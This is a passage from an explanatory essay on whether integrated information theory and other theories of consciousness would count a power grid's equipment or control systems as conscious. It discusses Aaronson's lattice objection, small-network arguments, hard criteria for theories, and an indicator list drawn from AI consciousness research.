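They describe this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to. An arithmetic test of long word problems might really measure reading. If the good readers in a class were also good at sums, nobody would notice until a child who was good at sums but new to the language took the test. Φ might likewise track consciousness in human brains, where efficient communication and experience occur together, and still give the wrong result for a power grid.

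Power grids probably appear on the list because of research on networks. Watts and Strogatz found short paths and high clustering in the western US grid, and short paths let information cross a network in few steps. Merker and colleagues' reply to their critics (2022) cites a large review of complex networks and Stanley Milgram's 1967 study of the small-world problem, which found that a few acquaintances can link two strangers. The physical grid also spreads information in the ordinary sense. When a large plant fails, the frequency falls throughout the interconnection within seconds, which signals to generators hundreds of miles away that supply is short.

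If Φ doesn't measure consciousness, one still has to explain why the human cortex combines differentiation with integration. Merker and colleagues think the combination serves some other function. Merker had already argued in a 2007 article that consciousness doesn't require a cortex. He pointed to children born with almost no cortex who are awake, smile and laugh, and prefer some toys and people to others. This evidence is hard to interpret, because some cortex often survives and smiling doesn't prove that a child feels anything. But if Merker is right about these children, consciousness can't be cortical integration.

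Rudrauf, Williford and others have a positive proposal, which they call the projective consciousness model. They start from the fact that people experience the world from somewhere, as a space that surrounds a point of view, with near things looking larger than far ones. They model this with projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective, and suggest that such a view helps a creature choose its actions. A power grid doesn't seem to have anything like it. Control rooms contain maps of the network, but nothing in the grid represents the world as seen from a place within it. (This application to the grid is an inference from the model.)

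### Information transfer and causal power

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 23 commentaries on the article, four of them by supporters of IIT. In the leading one, *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022) objected that the critics had misunderstood what the theory is about. They wrote that integrated information has "nothing to do with 'information transfer'" and that only certain physical systems can support consciousness.

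The difference between transfer and cause-effect power is clearest in a system where nothing changes. If the two units that copy each other are both on, they stay on forever. A recording of the pair would show no information passing between them, because neither unit's state ever changes. But the present state still determines the next one, and cutting both connections would reduce the probability of that next state from 1 to 1/4. The pair's φₛ is 2, the same as if the units kept switching. Merker and colleagues could reply that Φ then measures a *capacity* for transfer, which even an idle telephone line has, and that claim would be more defensible than their original one.

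Even this version has trouble with some small networks. Network scientists often measure how easily information could spread through a network by its global efficiency:

$$E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest route from node $i$ to node $j$. The efficiency is 1 if every node has a direct link to every other, and falls as routes get longer.

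Albantakis and colleagues analysed two networks of six units. In one, five units communicate only through a central sixth. If the links run both ways, no route is longer than two steps and the network's global efficiency is 0.67. In the other, each unit copies the one before it in a ring, so some signals need five steps and the global efficiency is only 0.46. If Φ measured efficient transfer, the network with the central unit should do better, but it breaks up into a pair and four separate units, while the ring forms a single whole. This suggests that an efficient network needn't be conscious under the current theory. However, global efficiency is only a rough stand-in for what Merker and colleagues mean by efficient transfer, because they also require the network's parts to be differentiated. The calculations also use IIT 4.0, which appeared two years after their article.

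### The four systems on the list

IIT's exclusion postulate creates a further problem for the list, since the theory's supporters count only a maximum of integrated information as conscious. Social networks are the weakest example. Under this postulate, a network has no experience of its own for the same reason that two people in conversation have no joint experience, which is that each person integrates more information than the group does.

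Gene-regulation networks, in which the products of some genes switch other genes on and off, often in loops, are harder to dismiss. Exclusion would prevent such a network from being conscious if it were inside a neuron that belonged to a larger conscious whole, but not if it were inside a liver cell, which presumably belongs to no such whole. Merker and colleagues include only some circuit boards. This is sensible because Tononi and Koch expect ordinary computers to break up into tiny systems but think that hardware with the right physical connections could be conscious.

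Whether IIT makes the power grid conscious is unsettled, because nobody has calculated whether any of the grid's three interconnections is a maximum of integrated information. *Upper bounds for integrated information* describes the exact calculation as infeasible even for larger biological systems, and instead works out how fast several of the theory's quantities can grow as units are added. Merker and colleagues therefore can't have derived their claim by measuring a grid. It is fair to conclude that IIT might make a power grid conscious, but not that it must.

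If an interconnection isn't a maximum of integrated information, something inside it almost certainly is, perhaps two generators that act on each other or a circuit in an electronic meter. IIT therefore still attributes experience to ordinary electrical equipment, although exclusion limits how large the conscious things are and the amount of experience may be minute. Anyone who finds it absurd that a power grid has experiences is unlikely to find it much more plausible that a pair of its generators does.

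Merker and colleagues say that such attributions bring IIT close to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. One commentary was titled *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?*, which is a fair question, because resembling an unpopular theory doesn't make IIT false. In *A call for comparing theories of consciousness and data sharing*, Eagleman, Eagleman and colleagues (2022) thought some of the criticisms had merit but it was too early to discard IIT. They want researchers to test the competing theories independently on shared data first. Such tests could show whether IIT is right about human brains, but they would bear on power grids only indirectly, because a grid can't report any experiences.

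### Aaronson's lattice of logic gates

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a related objection in 2014, using a system simple enough to analyse. The system is a regular array of logic gates, like a sheet of graph paper with a switch at every crossing. He and Tononi call it a "grid", but it has nothing to do with electricity supply, so it is called a "lattice" here.

Aaronson began with a circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which are what allow a CD player to recover music from a scratched disc. According to IIT, he argued, a large enough version of this circuit would be far more conscious than a person. Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, restates the objection for a simpler system, a network of XOR gates. An XOR gate with two inputs gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Changing either input always changes the output, so the gate never ignores a signal. (An AND gate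 gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so when one input is 0, the other makes no difference.)

The network's integrated information, Φ, depends on how its gates are connected. In a line of gates, cutting a single link divides the line in two, so Φ stays tiny however long the line is. In an expander graph, each gate has only a few links, but splitting the network into two large parts always breaks many links, so Φ can grow in proportion to the number of gates. A square lattice lies between the two. Cutting a 100-by-100 lattice down the middle breaks 100 links, which is the square root of its 10,000 gates.

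Cutting off one corner gate breaks only two links. If this counted as the weakest cut, Φ would be tiny for almost any network with few links per gate. To avoid this, one can divide the loss from each cut by the number of gates on its smaller side before comparing cuts. The corner cut then scores 2 ÷ 1, or 2, and the cut down the middle scores 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02. The middle cut has the lower score, so Φ is its loss before division, about 100.

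| Number of gates | Φ of a line | Φ of a square lattice | Φ of an expander graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 | about 10 | about 100 |
| 10,000 | about 1 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |

These figures follow Aaronson's estimates of how Φ grows and ignore constant factors. An engineer could exceed the Φ of a human brain, whatever that is, by building a big enough lattice. The lattice would only keep combining zeros and ones by the same rule everywhere, without learning, perceiving, planning or solving any problem.

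In a 14-page response, Tononi noted that Aaronson had used an outdated definition of Φ, but he set this aside and accepted the main point. He agreed that an expander graph of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a square lattice would be enough. Aaronson praises Tononi's honesty but thinks the answer refutes the theory.

The lattice is a stronger example against IIT than the power grid, because the theory's creator has confirmed that the lattice would be conscious. If a lattice that does nothing intelligent can be conscious, supporters of the theory also can't exclude the grid on the ground that it doesn't think.

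The two systems do have something in common, because both are spread over a surface and mostly link near neighbours. In a square lattice with as many nodes as Watts and Strogatz's map of the western grid, the average route would take about 47 steps. In the grid it takes about 19. The grid is therefore better connected than a lattice in this respect. But it has bottlenecks between regions, which a regular lattice doesn't have, and its controls work in the opposite way to XOR gates. An XOR gate passes on every difference it receives. Governors and operators try to remove differences, so that the frequency ends up near 60 hertz whatever happened earlier. One can't assume that a power grid has a high Φ just because a lattice of the same size does. (Tononi and Aaronson don't make this comparison, which is an inference from the two networks' structures.)

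### Can an absurd consequence refute a theory?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* lists Aaronson's objection as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects a claim because it leads to an absurd conclusion. In mathematics, that conclusion is usually a contradiction, which nobody can accept. The idea of a conscious lattice isn't contradictory, so the objection works only if people have good reason to be confident that the lattice isn't conscious. The argument about the power grid likewise depends on having good reason to be confident that the grid isn't conscious.

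Tononi thinks critics of integrated information theory aren't entitled to assume that a lattice isn't conscious just because this seems obvious. Science often overturns what seems obvious, as when astronomers showed that the Sun doesn't move around the Earth. He therefore thinks a theory of consciousness should be tested against facts, such as which parts of the brain matter for experience, rather than against intuitions about lattices.

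Aaronson replies that the comparison with astronomy assumes that researchers already agree on what "consciousness" means and only have to find out which things have it. He thinks they are still working out the meaning, and that clear cases settle it. If a thermometer based on a new definition of temperature gave boiling water a lower temperature than ice, it would have to be measuring something else, because "hot" has always meant whatever boiling water has more of than ice does.

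Aaronson makes the same point with continuous functions, which are roughly those you can graph without lifting the pen. The precise definition has some surprising consequences for strange functions, but a definition that made a staircase continuous and a smooth parabola discontinuous would be a bad one. For consciousness, his clear cases include awake people, who are conscious, and rocks, walls and Microsoft Word, which are not. The hard cases, where a theory might teach us something, are fish, fetuses, coma patients and hypothetical AI systems.

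Temperature also provides an example that helps Tononi. In a cold room, a metal railing feels much colder than a wooden one, and people who could judge only by touch would call this a clear case of a difference in temperature. A thermometer gives the same reading for both. People believe the thermometer partly because it agrees with touch in most other cases and partly because they can check it in other ways. For instance, they can put a piece of each railing into water that has stood in the same room overnight and see that neither cools the water. Physics also explains the mistake, since metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

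A good theory can therefore overrule a few clear cases, but IIT doesn't yet have the thermometer's advantages. It agrees with ordinary judgements about sleep and waking, but nobody has an independent way to check whether a lattice is conscious. Its supporters also need to explain why people would be wrong about lattices. They could say that people judge consciousness by behaviour, which is missing in a lattice and also in a dreaming person. That is a reasonable start, though it explains only why we might miss consciousness in a lattice and gives no reason to think it is there.

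Aaronson's argument is more convincing for clear cases of consciousness than for clear cases of its absence. A theory on which people who are awake and in pain are unconscious would clearly be about something other than consciousness. But people can learn what "experience" means from their own toothaches and dreams, without first deciding whether walls have it. If so, someone who believes that a wall is conscious may be wildly wrong but is still using the word correctly. It therefore seems better to treat the judgement that lattices and power grids aren't conscious as a very plausible belief than as part of the meaning of the word.

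A very plausible belief can still count heavily against a theory. If IIT implies that the lattice is conscious, the theory can't be more likely to be true than the lattice is to be conscious:

$$P(\text{IIT is true}) \leq P(\text{the lattice is conscious})$$

IIT implies that the lattice is conscious, so someone who is 99% sure that it feels nothing can give IIT a probability of at most 1%. Someone who gives IIT a probability of 30% has to give at least a 30% probability to the lattice being conscious. A person whose probabilities conflict could revise either one, and Tononi and Aaronson disagree about which to revise.

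The power grid is a weaker objection to IIT because it is uncertain whether IIT implies that the grid is conscious. Suppose that, if IIT is true, there is a 10% chance that some interconnection is a maximum and so is conscious. Then someone who is 99% sure that no interconnection is conscious can still give IIT a probability of up to 10%. The 10% chance is only an illustration, but any doubt about whether the grid is a maximum weakens the objection in the same way.

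### Tononi's positive case

Aaronson finds three further arguments in Tononi's response, each meant to show that IIT deserves enough trust to overrule intuition.

One argument for the theory is that it follows from self-evident features of experience. Aaronson doubts that the postulates are true, and is much surer that his toaster isn't conscious than that experience is "unified" in Tononi's sense. He also doesn't see how the formula for Φ follows from the postulates. He asks why one should consider only cuts into two parts and not three, and why the formula kept changing if the postulates determined it. Version 4.0 allows cuts into more than two parts, which answers his first question, and its definitions are more explicit. But it also changed the formula again, which supports his suspicion that general principles about experience don't lead to one particular number.

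Tononi's second argument is that IIT explains known facts about the brain, such as why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness despite its many neurons. Aaronson finds this ironic because Tononi treats it as an established fact that the cerebellum isn't conscious, when it might have a rich experience of its own that the person knows nothing about. Aaronson argues that if common sense is enough to rule out this possibility, it should also be enough to rule out a conscious lattice. He says he would be a million times more inclined to attribute consciousness to the cerebellum than to the lattice.

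Tononi can partly escape the charge. People who lose the cerebellum report little change in their experience, which is evidence about which tissue contributes to *their* consciousness. IIT correctly predicts this result whether or not the cerebellum has a separate mind. But this success mainly supports IIT as an account of which parts of a brain contribute to the experiences a person can report. It provides little evidence about whether something that cannot report, such as a lattice or a power grid, has experiences.

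In his last argument, Tononi asks Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The experience has a great deal of structure, even though it may seem empty. Every point is to the left or right of others, above or below them, near to them or far away. Tononi thinks that something physical must account for this structure, and that a lattice of connected elements has causal relations of the right form, whether its elements are on or off. If so, a lattice would have an experience something like that of empty space.

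Tononi's argument about a person looking at a wall concerns the mechanism that produces the experience, so it isn't quite fair to object that the wall has no experience and that the structure of the experience belongs to the person's brain. Parts of the visual cortex are in fact laid out as maps of the visual field. But those maps belong to a brain that is conscious for whatever reason. Even if a lattice in the brain explains why space looks as it does, it doesn't follow that a lattice by itself would experience space.

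Aaronson prefers to object that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, because some points are to the left of others and some lie between two others. If the structure of seeing a wall is evidence that a two-dimensional lattice is conscious, the structure of seeing a rope should be evidence that a line of gates is conscious. But a line has almost no integrated information. The lattice is not very integrated for its size either. Its Φ is about 1% of the number of gates when it has 10,000 gates and about 0.1% when it has a million, and the percentage keeps falling as the lattice grows.

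This objection holds only if a tiny Φ means no consciousness, but IIT 4.0 has no such threshold. It counts any maximum with a φₛ above zero as conscious, including the ring of six units, which is essentially a rope with its ends joined. A supporter of the current theory could therefore accept that some rope-like systems have a faint experience. That makes IIT more consistent, but it also means that the theory counts still more things as conscious.

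### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, over 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (Daily Nous, 2023) explains that they were responding to publicity about the theory after Koch lost a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers over how soon science would explain consciousness. The signatories worried about how IIT would affect medicine and ethics if people took it seriously. They said the theory implies that an inactive lattice of logic gates might be more conscious than a person, and that human fetuses might be conscious at a very early stage. Unlike claims about lattices, claims that fetuses or patients are conscious could influence laws and treatment.

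Some of the letter's opponents were critics of IIT. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took his doctorate with Tononi and has published papers and several book chapters on the theory's problems. He says the letter was so bad that it forced him to defend IIT in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He objects to letting a large panel of experts settle such debates by declaration.

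The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, where critics of IIT maintained that its core claims can't be tested, and Tononi and others answered that the dispute is a clash between two paradigms. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a system does or on its causal structure. A conscious lattice seems absurd on the first view, because the lattice does almost nothing, but the second view gives no such reason to rule it out.

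Attributing consciousness to strange things doesn't by itself make a theory pseudoscientific. If a power grid or a lattice definitely isn't conscious, and IIT implies that it is, then IIT is false, as many scientific theories are. A better objection is that nobody can test these particular implications, but that applies to any theory of consciousness that covers things other than people, including one on which grids and lattices feel nothing.

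### Integration as only one requirement

One could keep much of IIT without accepting conscious lattices by treating integrated information as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, as *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests. A system would also need what the paper calls cybernetic grounding, which means roughly that its integrated processes help it control itself and act in the world. A lattice of XOR gates has nothing to control, so it would not count as conscious, however high its Φ.

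This gives up IIT's central claim, that experience is identical with integrated cause-effect structure, and with it most of what makes the theory distinctive. It is still consistent with the results from sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, which show at most that consciousness in human brains requires integration. The power grid would be harder to exclude than the lattice, though, because it controls itself. Its governors detect and correct falls in frequency without outside help. Anyone who adds control to the requirements will have to say what kind is needed, and why holding a frequency near 60 hertz isn't enough.

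## Broadcast, recurrent processing and self-monitoring

Four groups of theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. Depending on the theory, a conscious system must broadcast information widely, send signals back to the areas they came from, represent its own states, or model its own attention. Generators and wires do little of this, but the computers and people that run the grid do much more, so they are the best place to look for these processes. Theorists developed these accounts for brains, so any application to the grid's control systems is an inference.

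### The grid's control systems

Sensors at substations and power plants measure voltages and power flows and detect whether switches are open or closed. They report to control rooms every few seconds. Some readings arrive late or are wrong, and many points have no sensor, so a program called a state estimator works out the most likely state of the network. It looks for the state $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

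$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$, $h_i(x)$ is what that sensor should read if the network is in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the sensor's typical error. Dividing by the error gives accurate sensors more weight.

Suppose two meters measure the flow along the same short line. One reads 102 megawatts, with a typical error of 1 megawatt, and the other reads 98, with a typical error of 2. The software estimates the flow at 101.2 megawatts, closer to the more accurate meter's reading. If a third meter, supposedly as accurate as the first, reads 40, the estimate drops to 74, which is far from all three readings. The software treats such a large mismatch as a sign of a faulty reading. It discards the 40, which fits worst, and the estimate returns to 101.2.

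Other programs use the result to simulate what would happen if a major line or plant failed, or to raise alarms for the operators. Automatic signals adjust the output of selected plants every few seconds, and dispatch instructions, typically issued every five minutes, set how much plants should generate.

The grid can run for a while without much of its monitoring. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout reported that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, failed almost two hours before the main collapse. The company's operators didn't realise this for more than an hour. The regional coordinator's state estimator was also out of action for most of that afternoon. The generators kept pushing and pulling on each other as usual, because their physical coupling doesn't depend on monitoring.

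### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version for the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes, such as those that recognise faces or words, work in parallel without consciousness. Their results compete for a workspace with limited capacity. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, by Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), describes the competition as winner-take-all. The winning result becomes available to the whole system, so a person can remember it, talk about it or act on it. According to the theory, this availability makes it conscious.

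In the brain, the workspace is supposed to consist of long-range connections between frontal, parietal and cingulate areas. Information enters it through ignition, a sudden amplification in which active areas excite each other. A toy example shows why ignition is all or nothing. Suppose activity doubles at each step if it is above 10, up to a maximum of 100, and halves if it is below 10. A signal that starts at 11 grows to 22, 44, 88 and then 100, and reaches the rest of the system, while one that starts at 9 falls to 4.5 and soon disappears.

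The main evidence comes from masking. If an arrow appears very briefly and a second arrow follows it, people often don't see the first one, but they still respond faster to the second when both point the same way. Brain recordings show that activity spreads much further through the cortex when people see a masked stimulus than when they don't. Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues point out, though, that it is unclear whether the extra frontal and parietal activity produces the experience or only helps people to report it.

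The grid's control systems meet a loose version of global workspace theory, because specialised programs work in parallel and an alarm can reach many operators and programs at once. They don't meet a strict version, which requires signals to compete for access to the workspace. A control system can display hundreds of alarms together, and a warning about a hot transformer doesn't have to displace one about low voltage. An interconnection also has no single workspace, since dozens of separate organisations have their own control rooms.

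Frequency is the one signal that reaches every generator in an interconnection, but it can carry only information about the balance between supply and demand, so different contents don't compete to be broadcast. A cascading blackout looks a little like ignition, because a small fault either dies away or spreads across several states. But the spreading failure gives the grid's specialised programs no new information to use until sensors report it.

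### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks visual experience can arise without a global workspace. When light reaches the eyes, signals first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas. This sweep can extract a lot of information, but on Lamme's theory it is unconscious. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the exchange continues for a while. He thinks frontal areas are needed only for reporting what one sees.

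Masking also supports this theory, as do recordings from single neurons in monkeys, where returning activity corresponds to awareness better than the first sweep does. Some experiments suggest that the brain can process a stimulus unconsciously for more than 400 milliseconds before the person sees it, much longer than a single neuron retains its input. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, conclude that signals must circulate to keep the information available long enough. Their argument shows why consciousness would need recurrent connections, but not why they would be enough.

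The grid has plenty of feedback. If any two-way influence counts as recurrent processing, two generators joined by a line have it. A stricter criterion requires feedback to organise sensory information, as the visual system does when it separates an object from its background. The generators do nothing like this, but the state estimator might. It usually starts with a guess about the network, works out what the sensors should read, compares this with the actual readings, changes the guess and repeats until the guess settles. This combines thousands of separate readings into a single, organised description of the network.

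It is hard to say what the grid's state estimator lacks. A defender of Lamme's theory could answer that perception presents a scene, whereas the estimator outputs a table of voltages and angles, but a pattern of firing neurons doesn't look like a scene either. Another answer is that only feedback between sensory areas of a brain matters. This excludes the grid but doesn't explain what is special about those areas.

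### Higher-order theories

On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Suppose a driver's visual system registers a red light and her foot moves to the brake. If nothing in her brain represents that she is seeing a red light, she doesn't consciously see it. In masking, the person represents herself as seeing the mask but not the earlier stimulus, so she is conscious only of the mask.

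In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found two timings of a mask at which volunteers identified a shape equally well but reported seeing it more often at one than at the other. Because performance was the same, a difference in how well the brain processed the shape couldn't easily explain the difference in reports. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex was higher at the timing with more reports of seeing. This fits the view that experience depends on a further process that monitors perception, although that process might affect only how willing people are to say they saw something.

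A control room's map of the network isn't a higher-order representation, because it represents voltages and power flows, which don't represent anything themselves. The test for faulty readings comes closer, because a meter's reading represents a flow and the software represents that reading as reliable or unreliable. In the example with three meters, the software in effect classifies the reading of 40 as an error. A very loose higher-order theory requires only this kind of representation of a representation.

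A strict theory requires the system to represent itself as perceiving something, which is more than labelling a number as bad. Nothing in the state estimator corresponds to the thought "I am seeing a flow of 101 megawatts". Philosophers disagree about how sophisticated such a thought must be. Requiring a concept of one's own mind is awkward, because it might rule out consciousness in infants and in many animals that seem to feel pain.

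### Attention schema theory

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano bases his theory on attention, the selection of some information for deeper processing. The brain keeps a simplified model of the body, the body schema, which helps it control movement. Graziano proposes that the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention. This model leaves out neurons and competing signals, so it depicts attention as something invisible that takes hold of things. When people describe this model, they say they have subjective awareness. People also use a model of this kind to work out what others are attending to.

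A 2014 experiment by Graziano and his colleagues connects the two uses. Volunteers first judged whether a cartoon face was aware of an object, while a brain scan showed which parts of the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain, were active. When the researchers then applied magnetic pulses to the same places, the volunteers became worse at detecting things they were shown. Pulses to nearby places had no significant effect. This suggests that judging another's awareness and being aware oneself share some brain mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a model of attention produces experience.

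Of the four theories, this one excludes the grid most clearly. Alarm software ranks warnings by importance, which is a crude form of attention. But the main model in a control room represents the network. It doesn't track which warnings the software ranks highest, predict how that ranking will change or attribute awareness to anyone.

Doerig and colleagues classify the theory as illusionist because it explains why people believe they have a special inner quality without accepting that the quality exists. On this view, asking whether the grid is conscious means asking whether it models its own attention as awareness.

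### Do the operators do the relevant work?

The brains of the operators in the control room meet even the strict requirements. An operator who faces a hundred alarms can attend to only a few. She perceives the screen as a scene, knows that she is looking at it and can keep track of her own attention. Someone might therefore argue that the grid has a workspace, located in its staff.

But the operators still have these abilities when they go home. The grid gives them information and carries out their decisions, but this doesn't make it conscious, just as a car doesn't become conscious when a driver gets in. If replacing the operators with software that follows fixed rules ends the competition for attention, that competition belonged to the operators and not to the network of sensors and machines.

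The case is harder if the operators together form a larger workspace. In an emergency, staff from several control rooms may join a conference call. Only one person can usefully speak at a time, people compete to be heard, and everyone hears the speaker and uses the information for a different job. On a loose reading, this is a global workspace, because it has limited capacity, competition and broadcast. Yet hardly anyone thinks a conference call has an experience of its own. Integrated information theory excludes it because each brain is more integrated than the group, but workspace theory has no such rule. To exclude the call, supporters of workspace theory would need to require much faster or richer broadcast than speech allows, and explain why speed or richness matters.

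### The small network argument

Herzog and colleagues make this kind of objection with tiny systems instead of large ones. They claim that for each leading model of consciousness, one can build a very small network that has the required features but that few people would call conscious.

- If recurrent processing is enough, two neurons that excite each other are conscious.
- If the requirement is a competition whose winner reaches a stable state with its inputs, seven neurons will do. Three neurons compete, three supply the inputs and one controls how strict the match must be. This network can support learning and working memory.
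- Three connected neurons firing in step meet a requirement of synchrony.
- A thermostat meets a requirement that perception guide action, with one neuron sensing temperature and another switching the heater.

Herzog and colleagues also build a nine-neuron network for Tononi and Edelman's dynamic core. It has three groups of three neurons, and the links between groups are so weak that each group counts as a functional cluster. Within a group, the neurons reach a shared state one bit at a time by majority vote. The first bit takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, so any number of bits can be set in under 200 milliseconds. Each neuron can therefore have any number of states, which raises the group's neural complexity without adding a neuron.

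Doerig and colleagues also argue that two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent centre would count as a global workspace, and that any computer program with two stages could satisfy the loosest higher-order theory. Shiller and colleagues accept that there are "fairly trivial ways" of satisfying every perspective in their model. They add that researchers devised most theories for humans, so it is unclear how strictly to apply the requirements to very different systems.

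A theorist could exclude these networks by requiring a minimum size. Herzog and colleagues object that a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a line of three. The power grid makes a minimum size even less attractive, since a theory that combines one with loose requirements may exclude the thermostat but include the much larger grid.

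Adding attention or some cognitive ability doesn't help much. A second group of a few neurons can influence which signals win, and a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people can.

Another possible reply is that tiny networks have a tiny amount of consciousness, a view that Herzog and colleagues attribute to Lamme. They ask what would happen if someone connected two conscious three-neuron networks. There might be one experience, two, or one for every group of neurons that meets the requirement. A brain contains billions of such groups, yet a person seems to have one experience at a time. Lamme's theory has no equivalent of the exclusion rule to choose among the groups.

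Theorists can also deny that they gave a sufficient condition. Stephen Grossberg proposes that all conscious states are resonant, meaning that signals passing up and down reinforce each other, but he doesn't claim that every resonant state is conscious. This is a good defence against both the small networks and the grid, but it means we can't use his theory to tell which resonant systems are conscious. Herzog and colleagues think that many proposed features are "trivially necessary rather than sufficient", just as a computer needs a power supply, but the power supply doesn't explain what it computes.

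*Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) simulates a deliberately minimal network to explain why people can miss an obvious but irrelevant stimulus when they are occupied with something else. A simple model of a workspace can help to explain human failures of attention without having the rich set of processes that a human workspace serves. If the theory requires processes for memory, planning, evaluation and report, seven neurons can't provide them. But a theory that requires these processes must also specify how capable each has to be, and if it does so precisely, someone could again build the simplest system that qualifies.

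### Four hard criteria

Doerig and colleagues included the small network argument in a list of four tests and applied all four to 13 theories. They present the list as a starting point and don't think a theory should be discarded for failing one test.

1. A theory should explain cases where the same kind of processing can occur with or without consciousness, such as masking. Otherwise it might explain perception or learning in general.
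2. It should answer the unfolding argument, which relies on the fact that a feed-forward network can match the behaviour of one with feedback.
3. It should explain why very small networks aren't conscious or accept that they are. It should also explain why a large brain has one experience instead of billions.
4. It should determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

The unfolding argument mainly threatens recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a patient's visual cortex with a feed-forward device that has the same inputs and outputs. The patient would behave and report seeing just as before. Recurrent processing theory implies that her visual experience has gone, or at least changed, but no report could reveal this. Doerig and colleagues conclude that experiments can't support such a theory.

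Their fourth test matters most for the grid, and they think it is hard to meet together with the third. If a theory is precise enough to apply to any system, a trivial system will probably satisfy it. A theory that relies on a vague idea such as "thought" or "modelling attention" avoids this problem but can't be applied to unfamiliar systems. They think higher-order theories could face either problem, depending on what counts as a higher-order thought. Global workspace theory does well on the fourth test, since it implies that any system with a workspace is conscious. But they think this counts too many systems as conscious, and suggest that the immune system also has a kind of workspace with broadcast. The grid's control systems are a similar case.

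The theorists didn't accept this assessment. In *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories* (2020), Lionel Naccache, who has worked on global workspace theory since 2001, welcomed the attempt but thought his theory passed the test very well. According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, those who published responses generally agreed that the field has too many theories, but disagreed with the criteria. Some objected that the criteria assume functionalism, the view that what matters is what a system's states do.

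This objection is strongest against the unfolding argument. If experience depends on a system's physical organisation, two systems can behave identically and differ in experience, so pointing to their identical behaviour doesn't refute the claim. *When philosophical nuance matters* describes the unfolding argument as an attempt to settle which kinds of theory are scientific before any experiments. The objection is weaker against the small network argument, because a theory about physical organisation must also specify which organisation is enough for experience.

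Another reply is that an architecture has to be active in the right way. In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) point out that the connections between the thalamus and cortex remain in place during deep sleep and anaesthesia, when consciousness is lost. A wiring diagram of a control room therefore can't show that the grid meets a theory's requirements. However, Aru and colleagues also think that supporters of workspace theory should accept that any artificial system with a computationally equivalent workspace is conscious. If someone rebuilt the grid's control software to include such a workspace, those supporters couldn't deny that it was conscious merely because it runs a power grid.

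### A list of indicators

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, draws 14 indicator properties from scientific theories of consciousness for assessing AI systems. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, but even having all of them would not prove that it is conscious. A journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, followed in 2025.

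The method assumes, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. This makes it reasonable to examine software without asking whether it runs on living cells. The table covers 11 of the 14 properties. Butlin, Long and colleagues didn't apply the list to power grids, so the judgements in the table are inferences.

| Indicator | Source of the idea | Grid's control systems |
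|---|---|---|
| Processing of inputs that uses feedback | Recurrent processing | Yes, in state estimation |
| Organised, integrated perceptual representations | Recurrent processing | Doubtful |
| Specialised modules working in parallel | Global workspace | Yes |
| Limited workspace with selective attention | Global workspace | No, except in the operators |
| Broadcast to all modules | Global workspace | Partly |
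| Using the workspace to consult modules in turn | Global workspace | Only in a fixed, routine way |
| Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | Higher-order theories | Yes, loosely |
| A predictive model of the system's own attention | Attention schema | No |
| Input processing based on predicting the input | Predictive processing | Partly |
| Learning from feedback and flexibly pursuing goals | Agency | Partly, with little learning |
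| A model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs | Embodiment | Yes, in simulations of the network |

The grid meets more of the indicators on this list than one might expect. It seems to meet even the one for embodiment, because the software can predict how changing a plant's output will change the readings from the grid's sensors. The grid also fits Shiller and colleagues' description of self-modelling quite well. That description includes a functional model of a system's own states that helps to predict its behaviour and understand its limits, and control-room simulations are largely used for these purposes.

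This may mean that the control systems are a slightly better candidate for consciousness than a system with none of these properties, such as a rock, or that the short descriptions leave out whatever makes the properties relevant in a brain. For example, the state estimator separates good readings from bad ones, but it uses a fixed statistical rule and handles a narrow range of measurements, while a person can doubt what she sees, move closer and look again. The second interpretation seems more plausible, but if it is correct, the score depends heavily on how the person filling in the table understands each description.

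The grid's software is good at monitoring and prediction but poor at selecting a few things to attend to. Its designers had little reason to impose a capacity limit that would force such selection, since computers can process thousands of readings in parallel and leave the final selection to people. If consciousness requires selection under limited capacity, the control systems lack it for this practical reason, not because they are too simple.

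### The Cogitate experiments

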